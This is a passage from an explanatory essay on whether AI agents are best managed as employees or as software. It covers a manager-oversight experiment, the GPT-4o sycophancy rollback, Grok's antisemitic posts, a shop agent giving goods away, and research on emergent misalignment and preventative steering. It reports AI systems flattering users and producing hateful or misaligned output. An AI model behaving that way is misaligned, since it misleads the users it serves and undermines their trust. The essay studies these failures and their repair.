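Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways can find an effect in some group by chance. Wiles and colleagues have a theory that fits this division, which is that people take the idea of an AI employee seriously only where their company does. They also divided the managers by industry, company size and how often they used AI, and found nothing similar. This makes it less likely that the chart is merely a sign of a big company or an enthusiastic manager.

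No one randomly assigned companies to put agents on their organization charts. A manager at a company that did so may have learned that its agents are tested before they join a team and that someone else usually checks their work too. If so, her habit of relying on those checks was reasonable at work but didn't apply in the experiment. Adding agents to another company's chart wouldn't necessarily create that habit.

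The introductions also differed in more than the name. In the tool version, the managers had drafted the documents themselves with software they hardly knew. In the employee version, ALEX-3 had drafted them and had been on the team for half a year. Whatever the system is called, people may reasonably check new software more closely than a system they have used for six months. They may also feel more responsible for a document they produced themselves. Because the employee version also included a reporting line and a history, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "employee". It does resemble what companies do more closely than a change of name alone would.

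Wiles describes the requests for further review as managers "kicking it down the road", but her data suggest that the requests were often sensible. Managers in this subgroup caught well under half of the errors on average, and anyone who caught fewer than half gained by asking for help. Those who read about ALEX-3 made the right choice about whether to ask about 17 percentage points more often than those who read about a tool. This was partly because they had caught fewer errors and needed the help more, but asking for help after a poor review is still safer than approving the work.

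These figures come from a March 2026 draft that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. A version with the subtitle *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight* followed in July. HRD's account of that version matches the draft on the main points, reporting that the description barely mattered to most managers but that accuracy fell by about 16% among the 23% whose companies list agents. A Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, covers a version with another subtitle. It also reports 813 managers, no significant average effect and a 17% drop in the subgroup.

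### "18% fewer errors"

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* summarises this experiment as a study of more than 1,200 managers, who identified 18% fewer errors when the author was an AI employee. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) also repeats it and adds that people were 44% more likely to pass questionable work up to a manager. None of the three mentions that these results come only from managers whose companies already list AI agents on a chart.

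The 1,200 managers took the survey, but the drop in accuracy comes from comparing two groups of about 55 people. For the large majority of participants, describing the AI as an employee made no measurable difference, and their accuracy was very slightly higher with that description. Someone who reads only the headline will conclude that giving an AI agent a name makes any manager careless, which the experiment didn't find.

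The percentage also makes the drop sound larger than it was. Within the subgroup, managers caught about 37% of the errors when they thought a tool had written the documents, and about 30% when they thought ALEX-3 had. In a document with ten errors, that is a difference of less than one error. The relative drop ranges from 16% to 19%, depending on the version of the paper and on whether one counts only errors caught or uses the combined score.

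Two other claims don't match the data. HRD reports that only the human employee's work received careful scrutiny, and Krass also says it received the most. In the March draft, however, managers who checked the human's work were no more accurate on average than those who checked the tool's. Kropp and colleagues say they found in a randomised experiment that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust, but the draft's evidence for this comes from correlations in the survey. Managers whose leaders call AI a teammate report less trust in how the company will use it, but those leaders may also differ in other ways. Worries about job security didn't change when the experiment varied the description at random.

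### Coaching the agent or investing in it

A manager who misses an error can't report it, so careless review can delay a repair even if it doesn't influence which repair people choose. Two questions in the experiment relate more closely to that choice. The researchers asked the managers whether they would rather hire more people or spend the same money on improving and integrating the AI system, and how willing they were to give feedback or coaching to help the drafts' author improve. If the employee frame changes how people maintain AI, it should change the answers to these questions.

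Describing the AI as an employee had no detectable effect on managers' answers about investing in the AI or about coaching. In the tool group, 88% preferred to invest in the AI (89% at companies without agents on a chart), and the employee description changed this by half a point. The coaching figure was 84% in the tool group (85% at companies without agents on a chart), and it changed by less than 3 points. Neither answer changed significantly among managers whose companies list agents on a chart, although the description had affected this group in other ways.

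One possible reason is that nearly everyone had already agreed. When 88% of people choose an option, a different description can raise that share by at most 12 percentage points. These managers were also unusually keen on AI, and about nine in ten of the tool group were excited about what it could do for their productivity. If the employee frame does make people more willing to invest in a system, it would be hard to detect in this experiment.

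A ceiling effect can't hide a decrease, though. Managers often replace employees who keep making mistakes, so some of those who read about ALEX-3 might have preferred to hire a person instead, but hardly any did. Willingness to coach also had room to rise, since managers who read about the human Alex were about 8 points more willing to coach than the tool group. Managers apparently saw more point in coaching a person than in coaching ALEX-3, and they were right, given how models work.

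Given the margins of error, the average effect could be up to about 6 points in either direction on investment, and anywhere from −3 to +9 points on coaching. Within the subgroup, the margins are so wide that the experiment could have missed even a 10-point change. The experiment therefore rules out a large general effect on these two attitudes, but provides little evidence about the companies where an effect seems most likely.

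Agreeing to coach an AI system in a survey also takes no effort. Almost every manager wanted a second reviewer when the request had no downside, but fewer than half did when it carried a risk. The description made a difference in the subgroup only when there was a risk. Managers might likewise disagree more about coaching if they had to spend time on it. The question about investment is vague, since "improving and integrating" could mean anything from editing the system prompt to retraining the model. No manager had to choose between a patch, a rollback and a restriction.

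### Feedback, dismissal and sanctions

Talking to ALEX-3 doesn't change the model's weights, so anyone who wants to coach it has to put the feedback somewhere it will last. In the shoe shop, that could be a line in the system prompt or the agent's notes, a check in the payment system, or a set of examples for fine-tuning. Of these, only fine-tuning would change the weights.

The Kenan Institute, a business research centre, recommends thinking of AI as an employee that can learn and "grow within the company". A manager who believes this may correct the same error every week and wait for improvement, but the agent will improve only if someone edits its notes or the developer releases a better model. Spinellis's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* warns that a company that depends on an outside model is also exposed to silent changes in its behaviour. ALEX-3 may have worked well for six months, but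 if the developer replaced the model last night, a different system did that work under the same name.

Dismissing the agent works no better. The shop can stop using it, but the developer will go on renting the same model to other shops. A second agent with the same model, instructions and tools will have the same weaknesses, because copies of a model have identical weights. Switching to a different model is the closest equivalent to replacing an employee, and it is an ordinary purchasing decision. Anthropic interviews some models before retiring them, much as an employer might interview departing staff, but the interview doesn't fix the fault a customer complained about.

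Mistakes can also spread further when every copy is identical. Spinellis notes that agents can turn a small misunderstanding into thousands of consistent errors. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that an employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. Because of one mistake in its instructions, the bot sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. A clerk making the same mistake would have needed weeks to send that many messages, and colleagues would probably have noticed by the first afternoon. But the retailer needed to correct the instruction only once, whereas retraining a large human team takes many conversations and doesn't always work.

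Sanctions also fail, because a model has no salary or career to lose. A warning, a lost bonus or the threat of dismissal works on people because they change their behaviour to avoid the consequences. Training adjusts a model's weights, but the shop's customer service department can't do that by putting an agent on probation. It can type a threat into the prompt, which may change some replies, as any instruction may. But the threat of bankruptcy in its prompt didn't stop Claudius, Anthropic's shop agent, from giving goods away.

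One manager in the study told the researchers that nobody was going to give the AI a low performance review or withhold its bonus, and concluded that a mistake "is on the technology" rather than on the human. The manager is right that the AI won't be penalized, but it doesn't follow that the mistake is the technology's responsibility. Kropp, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune (2026) that because software can't bear responsibility, some person has to, and that companies shouldn't let people shift it mentally to the AI. Companies can't count on shifting it legally either. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to disown its chatbot's statements.

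### What the employee frame gets right

Calling agents tools also has a drawback, because people install software and forget about it. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership notes that agents might take wrong actions, a risk beyond the wrong answers a chatbot might give. It advises companies to give each agent a role and a defined scope of authority, as they would an employee, instead of treating it as software that only needs installing. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, makes similar recommendations, adds regular evaluation and explicit accountability, and argues that thinking of agents as employees helps leaders decide which work to leave to people.

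This is good advice, and the shoe shop would have lost less money if it had followed it. New staff rarely get permission to refund any amount to any card in their first week. A manager who wouldn't allow this for a person might have allowed it for the agent without thinking, because permissions sounded like a technical matter. Thinking of the agent as a new employee prompts her to ask what it may do alone, who checks its work and when its authority should grow. OWASP, the software security organisation, recommends similar limits on permissions without mentioning employees.

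Some lessons from managing people also apply to how AI agents work together. Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026) describes Anthropic's finding that its best research systems didn't necessarily use the best or most expensive models, and depended on dividing up tasks well, as a good manager does. Unlike a human team, the article notes, such a system can add as many AI workers as it needs. A person still has to oversee them, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which draws on research about human organisations, treats how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring or missing too much as an open question.

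Calling an AI system an employee is probably most useful because it gives the system a named supervisor. Many companies don't have one, and an agent's instructions are unlikely to be rewritten if nobody knows who is in charge of it. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers by Asana, a software company, in which a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders by Wharton School researchers, described in Entrepreneur, about a quarter said the employee using an AI agent should answer for its serious mistakes, another quarter chose that employee's manager, and a similar share chose the risk team.

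The bank BNY shows that a company can call AI systems employees and still keep responsibility clear. It has had "digital employees" since 2025, and its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, said in Fortune (2026) that the bank governs and monitors them as strictly as its other technology and that people remain accountable. She gives no figures on errors, so this describes an intention more than a result. The approach also sounds much like good software management, and BNY could presumably have set the same limits for something it called a payments program.

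Wiles likewise recommends that a person own every agent and answer for its mistakes. Her experiment suggests that a reporting line alone doesn't achieve this. The managers who read about ALEX-3 knew that it reported to them, but in the subgroup they still took less responsibility for its work. Telling them explicitly that they would answer for its errors might have helped, but the researchers didn't try it. This would be worth testing on the tool group too, since those managers caught only about four in ten of the errors. A shop that relied on them to catch bad refunds would miss most of the bad refunds, whatever it called the agent.

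## Two faults handled as software bugs: GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's instructions

In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each had to repair a chatbot publicly within days. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and the new version flattered its users. In July, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted praise for Adolf Hitler. Both companies described the problem in the language of the tool frame ("update", "rollback", "regression") and responded roughly as a software company would to a bug. GPT-4o's fault was in its weights, while xAI traced Grok's to a few lines of instructions.

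### The update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a far more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement with users. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all focused on its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers fine-tune the model on examples of ideal answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

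For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs data probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

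Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The thumbs signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9, and a signal for friendly tone scores them 0.5 and 0.8. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average of the three scores.

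| How much each signal counts | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70% main, 30% thumbs | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 80% main, 20% tone | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 50% main, 30% thumbs, 20% tone | 0.62 | 0.68 |

An engineer who tested the thumbs signal and the tone signal separately would approve both, but a model trained on both would learn to flatter.

OpenAI also evaluates the combined model before release, so it had another chance to catch the fault. The results for maths, coding, chat performance and personality generally looked good. The safety tests mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new GPT-4o to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's.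 Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people were uneasy. It released the update based on users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

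The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI then promised to change how it releases models. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating false things with confidence) can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its April post, it had also promised users a choice of personalities, so they could adjust the model's manner without waiting for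 OpenAI to retrain it.

### Grok's old instructions

xAI published its explanation on Grok's X account late on Friday, 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some code that prepares posts for Grok. The change accidentally added a set of deprecated instructions to the ones Grok was already following. When staff noticed the antisemitic replies the next morning, they ran experiments, including ablations, in which an engineer removes one part of a system to see what difference it makes.

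xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was an instruction to match the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to repeat any hatred already in a thread.

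Some of the replies fit this explanation well. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with posts that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and Grok named Hitler. That was practically a leading question. But Engadget also reports that Grok sometimes brought up the Nazis without such prompting, which is harder to explain as an echo of the user.

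xAI switched off Grok's replies on X on the afternoon of 8 July, about 16 hours after the change. This was a restriction, and a patch followed. The company deleted the added instructions, removed the code that had brought them back and reorganised the surrounding system. It then simulated the posts that had set Grok off, to check that the replies had improved, and added monitoring and checks before release. xAI said that the fault had nothing to do with the underlying model and that no other service using Grok's models was affected.

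Outsiders can check only part of this. xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub since an earlier incident in May, but Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct doesn't appear in the published history. This is consistent with xAI's account that separate code added the line. It also means that anyone who read the published prompt to learn Grok's instructions saw only some of them.

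The published prompt did contain a similar instruction. Over the weekend before the incident, PolitiFact notes, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The company removed the line about political incorrectness on the evening of 8 July, but it isn't one of the three instructions xAI blamed. The timing gives xAI's version some support, because the published line had been in place for about two days when the incident peaked, and the old instructions for less than one. But the two sets of instructions may have reinforced each other, and xAI announced its experiments' findings without publishing the results.

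Before xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts, it was plausible that the fault was in the model's weights. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* quotes Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who suspected that people were seeing an early release of Grok 4 and that fixing it would probably require retraining. If xAI's explanation is right, the fault was in the instructions instead. Her guess was still reasonable, because a bad instruction and a bad tendency in the model can produce the same post, and only xAI could rerun the conversations without the instruction. The Grok account's first public response had also mentioned improving the model's training.

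### Why OpenAI couldn't delete the flattery

Deleting an instruction resembles a software patch because the instruction is text in a known place. An engineer can remove it, compare the results and restore it exactly.

Ordinary code does what its author wrote, including the mistakes, but the effect of an instruction depends on how the model responds to it, which varies with the other instructions, the conversation and the model's training. None of the three lines in Grok's instructions mentioned Hitler or Jews. If a shoe shop told its customer-service agent to reply like a human and match the customer's tone, the worst result would probably be overfamiliar emails. On X, Grok followed the same instructions in threads full of extremists. Reading the prompt carefully might not have been enough to predict what it would post.

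GPT-4o's flattery was in its weights, so OpenAI could not remove it by deleting a sentence from the prompt. Reinforcement learning had made many small adjustments to the weights, and those that made the model flatter people were mixed up with those that improved it. OpenAI could write instructions that discouraged flattery, which took one evening but left the tendency in the weights. It could train the model further, which would take longer and might introduce a new fault. Or it could return to the older version, whose behaviour it knew because millions of people had already used it. OpenAI edited the prompt first, then restored the older version while it tested new fixes.

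When OpenAI restored the old weights, it also lost whatever the update had improved. A programmer who finds one bad change among twenty can usually remove it and keep the other nineteen. To do the same with GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to repeat the training without the thumbs signal, or with less emphasis on it, and evaluate the result as a new model. "Rollback" therefore describes what the company did much better than "patch" would.

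Ordinary users don't see which part a company has changed. When Grok returned, one user complained that xAI had "labotomized" it, which would imply damage to the model itself. Grok's account replied that xAI had fixed a bug. "Bug" is more accurate, since xAI deleted some text and didn't change the weights. But the reply is poor evidence of what xAI changed, because a chatbot has no special access to information about its own repair and may be repeating a news report.

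### How long the repairs lasted

July was at least the third time since February that xAI had blamed one of Grok's faults on a change to its prompt. In February, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok was refusing to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to almost anything. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that it did so even in reply to a video of a cat drinking water. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", and The Decoder (2025) reported that the company restored the previous prompt.

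Restoring a prompt is quick, but it doesn't stop another person or piece of code from changing it again. xAI had already stopped using the July instructions, but they came back because the old code was still there.

Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering controversial questions. The Decoder found nothing in the published prompt that told it to do so, and repeated Willison's explanation that the model "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. Since there was no line to delete, xAI added an instruction, quoted in Willison (2025), that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. xAI made a separate edit to stop Grok 4 from giving its surname as Hitler. A rollback also doesn't remove reports of what an earlier version wrote, which a model that searches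 the web may find.

Neither of these faults came from the three deleted lines, so the July repair may well have fixed the problem those lines caused. But after the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to make politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt and left a similar permission in Grok 4's. Correcting only one of two versions of a program is a common mistake in software maintenance.

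Prompt edits can also have a wide effect. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under different versions of its instructions, and The Decoder summarised the results. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. On social topics such as abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left. So a short instruction to be politically incorrect changed answers on many subjects it didn't mention, but didn't fully override what Grok had learned in training. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and may have welcomed the broad shift, but it would be a side effect for a company that wanted to correct one answer.

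The GPT-4o update gives some evidence about whether a behaviour that training has suppressed can come back. If OpenAI's diagnosis is correct, the model's earlier training had never removed the tendency to flatter. The main reward signal had only kept it down, and when a later round of training gave that signal less influence, the flattery increased. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to bring it back. This is the company's early assessment rather than the result of an experiment, which would require training the model again with and without the thumbs signal and comparing the two. Still, it suggests that a developer needs to repeat its test for an old fault after every later round of training, including rounds that have nothing to do with the fault. (Training on a narrow task can also cause bad behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.)

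The rollback didn't correct GPT-4o's tendency to flatter either. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while" before April, and described the restored version only as "more balanced". The company reversed the increase in flattery but kept a model that still flattered users somewhat, until it later retired GPT-4o for other reasons.

### Did "update" make the change look minor?

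OpenAI called the April release an "update", the word people use for a new version of a phone app. The company later wrote that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected it to be "fairly subtle". One of the lessons it listed was that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

OpenAI's admission doesn't show whether the word "update" made the change seem small. OpenAI may have thought the change was small because it was an "update", called it an update because engineers thought it was small, or just used its usual word. It said it went ahead because the tests looked good and users liked the model. A shop manager who ignores a colleague's doubts about a charming new salesman because customers rate him highly makes the same mistake without any software vocabulary.

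OpenAI's staff also wrote about GPT-4o's "personality", described its updates as changes to that personality, and employed people to judge how it felt to talk to. They knew they were altering something like a character and released the update anyway. We can only guess whether calling the change an "update" influenced that decision, because OpenAI has published nothing from before the launch in which somebody argued that a mere update didn't need a closer look.

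Treating GPT-4o like other software is more likely to have done harm in the A/B test. These tests suit most software because a company can usually learn what it wants to know from users' reactions. A shop comparing two checkout pages, for example, can choose the one that produces more completed orders. But users who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses in its A/B tests, and it had just used thumbs data to train the model. It was checking the update with much the same measure that had helped cause the fault, so a good result provided little reassurance.

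A company that thinks of its model as a product may run A/B tests out of habit. These tests are useful for most updates, and OpenAI ran other tests as well. But it had no test for sycophancy, which a software company can write as easily as anyone else. The expert testers came closer to noticing the problem by talking to the model, much as people get an impression of a new colleague. This supports their method, though their impressions were too vague to identify what was wrong. It doesn't show that describing GPT-4o as a colleague would have stopped the launch.

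Musk changed his description of Grok's fault, but the repair stayed the same. He first said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which sounds like a criticism of an employee. He later blamed a "system prompt regression", using the programmers' word for an update that breaks something that used to work. By then, xAI had switched off the replies. Deleting the instructions was the quickest and cheapest way to get Grok working again, so the company had good reason to do it whatever Musk called the fault.

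The software vocabulary may have mattered more as a justification. Calling something a bug implies that it departs from what the developer intended. OpenAI could point to its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. xAI's case is less clear. xAI said the old instructions came back by accident, but somebody had written them on purpose, and the company had deliberately given Grok a similar instruction that same weekend. Blaming the antisemitic posts on "deprecated code" accurately describes how the lines got into the prompt but doesn't explain why anyone had wanted a chatbot that offended people. The February explanation placed responsibility on an employee instead. Babuschkin said the person who changed the prompt had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

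### The case for treating a model as software

Defenders of the tool frame can point out that both companies acted within days, and that software practices made this possible. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o and could move everyone back to it, so the update was gone five days after the first users received it. xAI could see when its code had changed, rerun the posts that caused trouble and test the instructions until it found the ones responsible. Willison, a programmer, called OpenAI's first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service failure to explain what broke and how they will prevent it from happening again. He also described the fault as a bug in ChatGPT's personality, apparently without finding it hard to combine the ideas of a bug and a personality.

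In the first week, thinking of the model as an employee or an organism is less useful than thinking of it as software. A manager can't restore a rude employee to an earlier version, so someone who thought of the model only as an employee wouldn't keep a copy of one. Someone who thought of it as an organism might have wanted to study how the flattery developed, which is worth doing once people have stopped receiving it.

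Several of Grok's faults also came from too little software discipline, although xAI described each incident in software engineering terms afterward. Well-run software teams require a second person to approve each change, which might have stopped the changes made in February and May. They also test the whole system before it goes live, which might have caught the old instructions in July. Willison recommended that xAI publish its prompts automatically because its manual process wasn't keeping up.

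OpenAI's reforms also support this view. The company continued to treat GPT-4o as software. It made personality a "launch-blocking" concern, so flattery can stop a release just as a security hole can.

The hardest objection to treating flattery as a software bug is that the company may be slow to find out about it. Users complain when a program crashes, but many of the people GPT-4o flattered were getting what they wanted, at least for the moment, and pressed the thumbs-up button. A company can't decide to roll back an update until it realises there is a problem, and OpenAI took a weekend even though, by its own figures, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A milder increase in flattery might have gone unnoticed for months.

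OpenAI accepts that its tests will miss some problems, which will appear only when people use the model. It also wrote that it hadn't focused enough on how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the update was prompted by Kashmir Hill's article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". A software team can test for that kind of harm, but someone has to think of it first, and an engineer who sees the model only as a program that answers questions is less likely to think of it.

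## Vaccination and growth as guides to retraining

OpenAI couldn't delete GPT-4o's flattery because training had produced it and nobody had written it. Some experts describe training as growth. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quotes a favourite saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Similarly, developers choose a model's architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but the mechanisms that produce its answers form during training.

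Amodei hopes developers will be able to repair a model that tends to lie in the way a doctor might treat a disease, using an MRI scan to diagnose it, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether the drug is working. In early work toward this, Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet. By strengthening one of them, they produced a version that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts.

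Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and conclude that nobody should build superhuman AI. In a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, they write that engineers "failed at crafting AI, but eventually succeeded in growing it". They liken training to evolution, which gave peacocks tails that make it harder to flee predators, and warn that "You don't get what you train for." If they are right, retraining a dangerous model won't make it reliably safe. *Resources for Chapter 2*, an online supplement to the book, argues that AI isn't "just another tool".

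Amodei wants to diagnose and treat models, while Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop. Both sides accept that models are grown, so that idea can't explain or resolve their disagreement, which is about whether people can learn to find and correct the faults in time.

### What engineers choose

Understanding AI's reviewer accepts that models are grown, but points out that developers can already change the models' behaviour by prompting or fine-tuning and will probably still be able to in future. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence.

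*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a more developed alternative. "Normal" technologies can still be important, and the two count electricity and the internet among them. They expect AI to transform society over decades and control to stay "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this view leads to fundamentally different remedies than a view of AI as humanlike, and they want policymakers to focus on resilience. For the shoe shop, this would mean relying on a payment system that rejects forbidden refunds no matter how the model has changed.

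They call this the most likely outcome but admit they can't be certain. According to a summary in the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they also leave "superintelligent" AI out of their account of how people and machines will divide work, because they find the usual concept incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about that kind of AI, so the two pairs are partly arguing about different kinds of AI.

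For today's models, the comparison with growth can hide developers' decisions. An announcement that GPT-4o had "developed" a flattering personality would have been true but would have left out the thumbs-up signal used in training and the missing test for sycophancy, both of which OpenAI could address.

### A narrow fault that spreads

Experiments on emergent misalignment give both sides some support. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The models learned to write such code, but they also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the affected models scored only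 47.4%. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model.

The rates vary with the model and the data. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and asked it 24 open-ended questions in unrelated conversations. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The share was 4% after training on insecure code and 20% to 26% after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice.

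The training data need not be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Kaczér and colleagues cite one explanation, that making a model bad in general takes a smaller change to the weights than making it bad in only one area.

This supports Olah's saying, because the engineers chose every training example and still got behaviour that none of the examples contained. Someone who thinks of retraining as a patch would test only the model's code and miss what it says about Nazis.

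But Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure answers after rewriting the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests, and neither did models trained on secure code. Rewording the requests in the training data had apparently prevented the misalignment, which is the kind of control engineers are expected to have.

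Later tests showed that the same rewriting had hidden some of the damage. When Dubiński and colleagues worded their questions like the classroom requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Diluting bad data with good data can hide more damage. GPT-4o models trained on up to 90% insecure code, with the rest ordinary helpful conversation, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test. When the researchers asked for answers in a template that looked like code, the rate rose to 25% for models trained on 90% insecure code.

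In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on recipes, some of which contained poison, but only in dishes with fish. When poisonous fish recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Retraining afterwards worked better. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation reduced misaligned answers to nearly zero, and to 0.41% when the code template was used. A developer would welcome that result, but 0.41% of a popular chatbot's conversations would still be a large number.

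### Preventative steering

It would be better to keep the bad behaviour from spreading, and two methods try to do this by supplying the bad trait artificially while the model trains. Both borrow from the language of vaccines. Chen and colleagues introduced one of these methods, preventative steering, in 2025, and Anthropic compared it loosely to vaccinating a model with a dose of "evil".

The dose goes into the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Researchers put the same questions to a model under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful. They keep the questions on which both prompts produced the intended behavior, average the activations for each set of answers, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one to get a persona vector, *e*. During fine-tuning, they replace the activations *h* at one layer of the model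 with *h* + α*e*, where α sets the size of the dose. When training ends, they stop adding the vector.

A simplified example shows why this might help. Suppose a model starts with an evil score of 0 and needs a score of 5 to reproduce the bad examples. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 5. If the vector supplies 4, the weights need to supply only 1, and that 1 is all that remains when the researchers remove the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also explains the method as relieving the model of the need to change.

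Kaczér and colleagues instead say that it forces the weights to compensate by shifting away from the trait. In the simplified example, that would happen if the vector supplied 7, because the weights would then have to supply −2. The two accounts may therefore describe different doses of the vector.

In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, preventative steering cut misaligned answers by about 97% on average. The model could still learn useful things. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, it scored 49% with steering and 42% with ordinary fine-tuning. But steering did limit what the model learned from the bad data. Bad legal advice appeared in 23% of answers about law after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 4% after steering. This can be a problem for a company that sells fine-tuning, because it wants its customers' models to learn what is in the data. Some customers have good reasons to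 want odd behaviour, such as insecure code for testing security software.

The method failed in reinforcement learning. Without steering, training raised a small model's score on maths problems from 66% to 91%. Training with a weak dose of the evil vector left the score at 66%, and a stronger dose lowered it to 38%. A steered model probably writes too few good answers for the training to reward.

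### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction that states the trait in words, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to every training example. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

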